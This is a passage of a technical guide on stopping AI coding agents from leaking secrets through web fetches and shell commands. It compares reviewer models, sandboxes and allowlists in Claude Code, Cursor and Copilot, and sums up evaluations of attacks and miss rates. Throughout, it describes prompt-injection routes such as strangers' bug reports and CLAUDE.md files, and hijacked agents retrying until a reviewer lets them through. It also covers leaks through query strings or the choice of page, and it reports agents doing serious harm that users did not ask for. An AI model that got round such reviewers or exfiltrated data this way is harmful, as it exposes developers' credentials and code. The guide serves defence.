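A developer can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't fetch anything from example.org". The reviewer treats this as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

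Claude Code ignores reviewer settings in a project's own files, so a stranger can't use them to add exceptions through a repository. But the reviewer reads the project's CLAUDE.md, which the stranger may also have written. Anthropic presents that file as a place for instructions such as "never force push", and doesn't explain how much weight the reviewer would give a permissive instruction.

### What happens after a block

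When the reviewer blocks a fetch, the agent is usually told which rule the fetch matched and can try something else. The user can find the blocked action in `/permissions` and let the agent retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. In a scripted run with no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

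These limits matter because a hijacked agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the reviewer, the agent would succeed at least once 16% of the time with three attempts and 69% of the time with twenty. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but the miss rate for single actions still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

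A separate scan on Anthropic's server checks web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them. If a page appears to contain a prompt injection, the scan adds a warning but still passes the page to the agent. The injected text can cause a leak only if it influences the agent despite any warning and the resulting request gets past a reviewer that never saw the text. Anthropic argues that getting past both checks is much harder than getting past either one alone.

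### Auto-review and Assisted permissions

Cursor's Auto-review uses small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as the fallback. According to Cursor, the reviewer can read and search files on the developer's machine, for example to check a script before the agent runs it. It could therefore check whether a string in a URL also appears in a password file, although Cursor doesn't say it does this for fetches. Reading files also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in them, a risk that Claude Code's design avoids. Cursor's sandbox covers only shell commands, so it won't stop a fetch that the reviewer wrongly allows.

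Copilot's Assisted permissions, available in VS Code's Copilot harness, has a model assess each tool call and prompts the user if the model doesn't approve it. Claude Code and Cursor instead return the refusal to the agent first, and the agent may find another way without involving the user. VS Code and Cursor both warn that their models can make mistakes, but neither company's documentation gives an error rate.

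### What the later tests measured

Besides the study in which testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did, Anthropic published three other evaluations of auto mode in August 2026, all of which it had arranged.

The first was a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

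That figure covers both attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't. On the unseen set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had also missed 12% of the unseen set, the improved one would miss nearly 8%, so it hadn't just learned the attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic gives no separate result for data leaks, which were one of three groups of attacks.

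Trajectory Labs ran the second test, which used the 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts each. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded without a reviewer, so there were very few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about what a reviewer can add. Successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell by about 70%, from 137 of 720 in Full Access mode to 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Codex's own reviewer, Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the result. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it didn't measure either company's own browser safeguards.

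Anthropic's third evaluation used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison uses real work, but people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The sample also includes only flagged sessions from accounts that share data for training. If the safety system flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, their rate of harm would look lower even if the reviewer made no difference. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined.

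### An independent test with hidden damage

Wu, Chen and colleagues at Singapore Management University tested auto mode in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). They used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so their results apply more to auto mode's design than to Anthropic's models.

In each of 102 tasks, the user asked for an ordinary command that also did hidden damage. For example, `make migrate`, which updates a database, also deleted three tables. The damage went through in 62.7% of these tasks, compared with 14.8% of another 682 tasks where the danger was often easier to see.

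The researchers then replaced Claude Code's reviewer with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated container, gives a model a report of what the command did, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. With the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the first set and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the second. The researchers have an interest in Caper doing well, but the size of the first drop suggests that the original reviewer mostly lacked information.

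The tests covered only shell commands, and a tool can't try out a fetch in the same way, because any secret in the request leaks as soon as a real server receives it. But Caper also reports which files a program read before it tried to connect to the network. A reviewer that knew the agent had just opened a password file would have more reason to question a strange address.

### Yan's comparison of three ways to decide

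Yan's August 2026 experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant, compared approving each action with a reviewing model and with rules that people wrote themselves. All three groups faced the same 18 actions, including the 7 unwanted ones:

| | Approve each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
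| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Claude Sonnet 5 approved none of the unwanted actions. It judged each action once, before the study began, allowing 8 and passing the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the participants. The participants then approved the unwanted ones 46% of the time, which made the model appear to do slightly worse than people on their own.

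If the model had blocked those ten actions instead, none of the unwanted ones would have gone through, but neither would 3 of the 11 that the task required. Copilot's Assisted permissions resembles the version Yan tested, because the user decides whenever the model doesn't approve. That protects people who read the prompts, but people who don't may overrule a correct warning. However, one judgment on each of seven scripted actions is far too little data to estimate the model's error rate.

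The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because someone approved them at a prompt. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model review group wasn't after correction for multiple comparisons.

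A domain rule is much more specific than a rule about "sending", so developers might find it easier to choose "never" for a site. Participants also had no real money or data at stake. But an ask rule has the same weakness for fetches, because it protects developers only if they read the prompt.

### Objections to model review

A reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same company. Anthropic's main answer is to keep the reviewer from reading the hostile page or the agent's reasoning. This should help with prompt injection, but it doesn't help when both models misread what the user wanted, which was the usual cause of the misses Anthropic examined. A reviewer from another company can also miss problems. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent and reviewer came from different companies, and most of the hidden damage still went through.

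A model's decisions are also harder to predict than a rule's. A developer can read a deny rule for files.example.com and know that WebFetch won't contact that domain. The reviewer's answer depends on the conversation, and Anthropic can change the reviewer's model and default instructions in an update. But Claude Code's domain rules can't inspect a query string, which contains the secret in the simplest kind of leak. Claude Code applies deny rules first, so a developer can combine the two by writing rules for sites that the agent must never contact and leaving the reviewer to judge the rest.

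The third objection is that people stop watching when a model answers for them. After three blocks in a row, the prompt may go to someone who hasn't looked at the session for an hour, and whose approval restarts auto mode. Supporters of auto mode can reply that many users weren't watching closely before. Yan's results give the objection only weak support. People with model review approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% among those who saw every action, and the session lasted minutes. Nobody seems to have tested developers after weeks with a reviewer.

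## Which settings leave the least room for a leak, and what do they cost?

The settings that leave the least room for a leak keep the agent from reading any passwords, limit its shell commands to one or two hosts, and name an exact host in every fetch rule. They add few prompts, and their main drawbacks are setup time and commands that fail.

Suppose a company keeps its code in a private repository. Its coding agent looks things up on docs.example.com and docs.example.org, and installs packages from registry.npmjs.org. It also reads bug reports that strangers post on the company's public GitHub issue tracker. The project folder contains a `.env` file with a database password.

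### Which measures remove the most

Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach does the most to prevent leaks. If the agent never reads a password, it can't put it in a query string, an upload or a pattern of downloads. In any tool, the developer can keep real passwords outside the project folder and give the tests a throwaway database. Private code can still leak because the agent has to read it to do its work.

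A sandbox that can reach only a short list of domains comes next, since a single shell command could otherwise upload the whole repository. The sandbox also needs limits on file access. Anthropic points out that without network limits a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, and that without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

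Naming exact hosts in fetch rules removes less of the risk. The model can still leak code by putting it in a URL on an approved site, but only that site's operator receives it. Regular reviews and expiring approvals remove permissions the developer no longer needs, so they help most on machines with years of saved rules.

### A configuration for Claude Code

The developer can save these settings outside the repository, for example as `~/strict.json`:

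```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true,
    "deny": ["Read(.env)"],
    "allow": [
      "WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)",
      "WebFetch(domain:docs.example.org)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
      "deniedDomains": ["docs.example.com", "docs.example.org"],
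      "strictAllowlist": true
    }
  }
}
```

This command starts a session with them:

```
claude --permission-mode manual --settings ~/strict.json
```

| Setting | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Reading keys in the rest of the home folder | Everything in the project |
| `Read(.env)` | Reading the password file, including from a sandboxed script | Secrets in other project files |
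| The two `WebFetch` rules | Nothing, but they save prompts without approving other hosts | Any path or query string on those two sites |
| `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable` | Running commands without a sandbox | Hooks and local MCP servers, which run outside it |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | Retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox | Commands that the developer has excluded from the sandbox |
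| `allowedDomains` and `strictAllowlist` | Commands connecting to hosts other than the registry | Uploads to the registry |
| `deniedDomains` | Commands using the access that the fetch rules would give them | Fetches from the same sites |

Claude Code's fetch prompt has no option to approve a site for one session, but rules in a file passed with `--settings` apply only to sessions the developer starts with that file. According to Anthropic, turning off unsandboxed retries in that file also makes Claude Code 2.1.285 or later ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox.

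Some ordinary work will fail. Tests that load `.env` need another file with throwaway credentials, and the developer has to push code to GitHub from a separate terminal. Blocking the home folder can also hide programs that the tests need. The configuration in makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* blocks the folder with a `denyRead` entry and then reopens `~/.rbenv` and `~/.nvm`, where version managers keep Ruby and Node. The Config tab of `/sandbox` lists the settings in effect, which helps trace such failures.

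A private registry would also need a token. Claude Code can mask the token by giving commands a placeholder, which the sandbox's proxy replaces with the real token on requests to chosen hosts. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this, and the decryption feature is still experimental. If decryption is off, the registry receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token doesn't leak.

WebFetch remains outside the sandbox, and Claude Code's built-in documentation sites still load without a prompt. To apply the network list to fetches too, the developer can run all of Claude Code in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is in beta. The list then has to include the two documentation sites and the addresses Claude Code uses to sign in and reach the model.

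### A configuration for Copilot

In Copilot CLI, the developer can approve the documentation sites when starting the program:

```
copilot --allow-url=docs.example.com --allow-url=docs.example.org
```

These approvals end with the session. They leave any path or query string on the two sites open, as in Claude Code.

The developer then turns on the sandbox and allows docs.example.com, docs.example.org and registry.npmjs.org in its network settings. The documentation sites have to be on the list because Copilot's sandbox can also restrict fetches. Listing them also lets shell commands reach them.

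This list blocks github.com, so the agent can't fetch the bug reports. Adding the host would let commands contact all of GitHub, so it's safer for the developer to paste in the text of each report. The pasted text can still be harmful, since the model reads whatever the stranger wrote.

By default, GitHub limits Copilot CLI to the folder where it starts, its subfolders and the system's temporary folder. That keeps it away from most keys in the home folder, although the CLI can miss paths in complicated shell commands. The project's `.env` file is inside the permitted area, so protecting it means moving it out of the project.

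In VS Code, the developer can choose Manual permissions, approve the two sites with "Allow in this session" and restrict the sandbox in the same way. Microsoft recommends running `/sandbox policy` to check the restrictions in effect. It also advises checking which credentials sandboxed programs can use, because these may include the developer's Git and GitHub logins.

### A configuration for Cursor

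Most of Cursor's controls are in its settings window:

| Setting | Choice | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Access | Workspace | Reading outside the project without approval | Everything in the project |
| `.cursorignore` | A line containing `.env` | The agent seeing the password file | Secrets in other project files |
| Run mode | Allowlist, with sandboxing on | Unapproved fetches from unsaved sites | Commands that the developer lets out of the sandbox |
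| Fetch allowlist | The two documentation sites | Nothing, but it saves prompts | Any address on those sites, in later sessions too |
| Network mode | "sandbox.json Only", with registry.npmjs.org in the file | Commands reaching Cursor's default hosts | Uploads to the registry |

Cursor gives a project's `sandbox.json` priority over the user's own file and the settings window. A repository's file can therefore set Read Access back to System, which lets the agent read outside the project without asking. The company controls its own repository, but a developer who uses the same setup for someone else's code should read the project's `sandbox.json` first.

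### How many prompts these choices add

Consider a week of five sessions in Manual mode. In each one, the agent fetches three pages from docs.example.com, two from docs.example.org, two bug reports from github.com and one page from a site it hasn't used before. That makes 40 fetches:

| How the developer handles fetches | Prompts per week | Fetches without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each one | 40 | 0 |
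| Approves the documentation sites at the first prompt of each session | 25 | 15 |
| Allows the documentation sites by exact host, in advance | 15 | 25 |
| Also allows github.com | 5 | 35 |
| Allows every host with a wildcard | 0 | 40 |

The third row is the best choice for this project. Three prompts a session are few enough to read, and they all concern pages written by strangers or hosted on unfamiliar sites. Allowing github.com would remove only two of them, and it would approve every page anyone publishes there.

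Approvals that expire add ten prompts a week if the developer grants them at the prompt, as in VS Code. In Claude Code or Copilot CLI, they add no prompts if the developer supplies the rules at startup.

Keeping secrets away from the agent adds no fetch prompts, though Cursor's Workspace setting adds a prompt for each read outside the project that isn't on its allowlist. A sandbox usually reduces the number of prompts. Inventive HQ reports that Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission prompts with sandboxing in internal use. That figure covers prompts in general, and Claude Code's sandbox doesn't remove any fetch prompts.

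### How to review saved rules

A review should start with hosts where strangers can publish, then move on to wildcards, and then to sites the developer no longer recognizes. In Claude Code, the developer has to open `/permissions` in each repository. Approvals in Copilot and the Cursor CLI apply more broadly, so the developer has fewer places to check.

When in doubt, it's better to delete a rule. If a developer finds twelve saved sites and recognizes only the two documentation sites, deleting the other ten leads to at most ten extra prompts, which appear only as the agent needs those sites again. Reviewing the list once a month is probably enough, plus a check whenever a project ends.

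A review can't undo a leak, and resetting the approvals doesn't invalidate a stolen key. If an agent has contacted an unexpected site, Microsoft advises stopping the task, checking what the agent sent and replacing any exposed credentials through the service that issued them.

### Checking where an address came from

Even the strictest host list lets the agent send a key to a host on the list, such as docs.example.com. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a check that can stop this by looking at where the full URL came from.

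Anthropic's API fetch tool accepts only addresses already in the conversation. In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) found the same limit in the consumer Claude app.

By default, the API tool also accepts addresses in the results of the application's own tools, even if the model wrote those addresses. For example, the model can run a program that prints an address and then fetch that address. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, describes two defenses. Developers can use a setting called `url_sources` to exclude the results of some or all tools as a source of addresses. The fetch tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the credential is in the system prompt or the user's own message. This exception doesn't cover a key that the model found in a file.

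OpenAI checks whether an independent crawler has already seen the exact address in public. It says it doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because some of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and because strict lists cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through them.

The two checks treat some addresses differently:

| Address | Anthropic's API tool | OpenAI's check |
|---|---|---|
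| The user typed it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| A web search returned it | Accepts it | Accepts it if the crawler has seen it |
| The model added a key from a file | Refuses it | Warns the user or refuses it |
| It was in a stranger's bug report that a tool returned | Accepts it by default | Accepts it if the crawler has seen it |
| It is an ordinary public page, but the choice of page carries information | Accepts it if it was in the conversation | Accepts it if the crawler has seen it |

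OpenAI's entry for typed addresses comes from *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The post calls the check a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible through the choice of public pages, as in the last row. It suggests caching pages for a few minutes or refusing repeat visits, so an attacker learns less from each session. WebFetch already caches pages for 15 minutes, but this doesn't hide the first visit to each page.

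OpenAI's check also causes extra prompts for sites that its crawler doesn't cover. Users have to confirm every link to a site that opts out of indexing, and they would probably have to do the same for a company's internal documentation.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a research system that checks both where an address came from and what it contains. FORGE accepts addresses from the user's request or another trusted source. It accepts other addresses only if the user has authorized browsing and the address carries no data from the agent's context. Text in a bug report can't supply that authorization. The rule still depends on recognizing data in an address, which is hard when the choice of page itself conveys the information.

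The documentation for the three coding agents doesn't describe a check like these for their local fetch tools. One reason may be that agents often compose useful addresses, for example by adding a version number to a documentation link. A tool could prompt the developer about those addresses instead of refusing them. If the model composed 10 of the week's 40 addresses, the developer would see 10 prompts, compared with 15 under exact host rules. A prompt would appear if the model added a key to a documentation address. Nobody seems to have published the real share of composed addresses.

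### When more risk is reasonable

Much of this effort is unnecessary if there is nothing to steal. Suppose a developer copies an open-source project into a temporary container with no passwords. A prompt injection could still waste time or damage the copy, but the code it could leak is already public. Auto-approving every fetch is sensible in this case, because prompts would slow the work and protect very little.

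The container still holds one secret, the credential the agent uses to reach its model. Using a separate API key that the developer can revoke afterwards limits the harm if it leaks. The developer should also review the agent's changes before running the code elsewhere, because harmful changes can remain in the code after the container is deleted.

The company's private repository doesn't qualify, because the code is confidential. Anthropic warns that any isolated environment with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. A disposable machine for this project needs a short network allowlist as much as a laptop does, and perhaps more, because some cloud agents, such as Cursor's, never ask for approval.

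Cloud services can limit exposure in other ways. OpenAI gives Codex's setup scripts full internet access so they can install packages, then by default turns it off before the agent starts. A company using this approach could remove even the package registry from its list of allowed domains. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a proxy checks each Git request before adding the token, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch.
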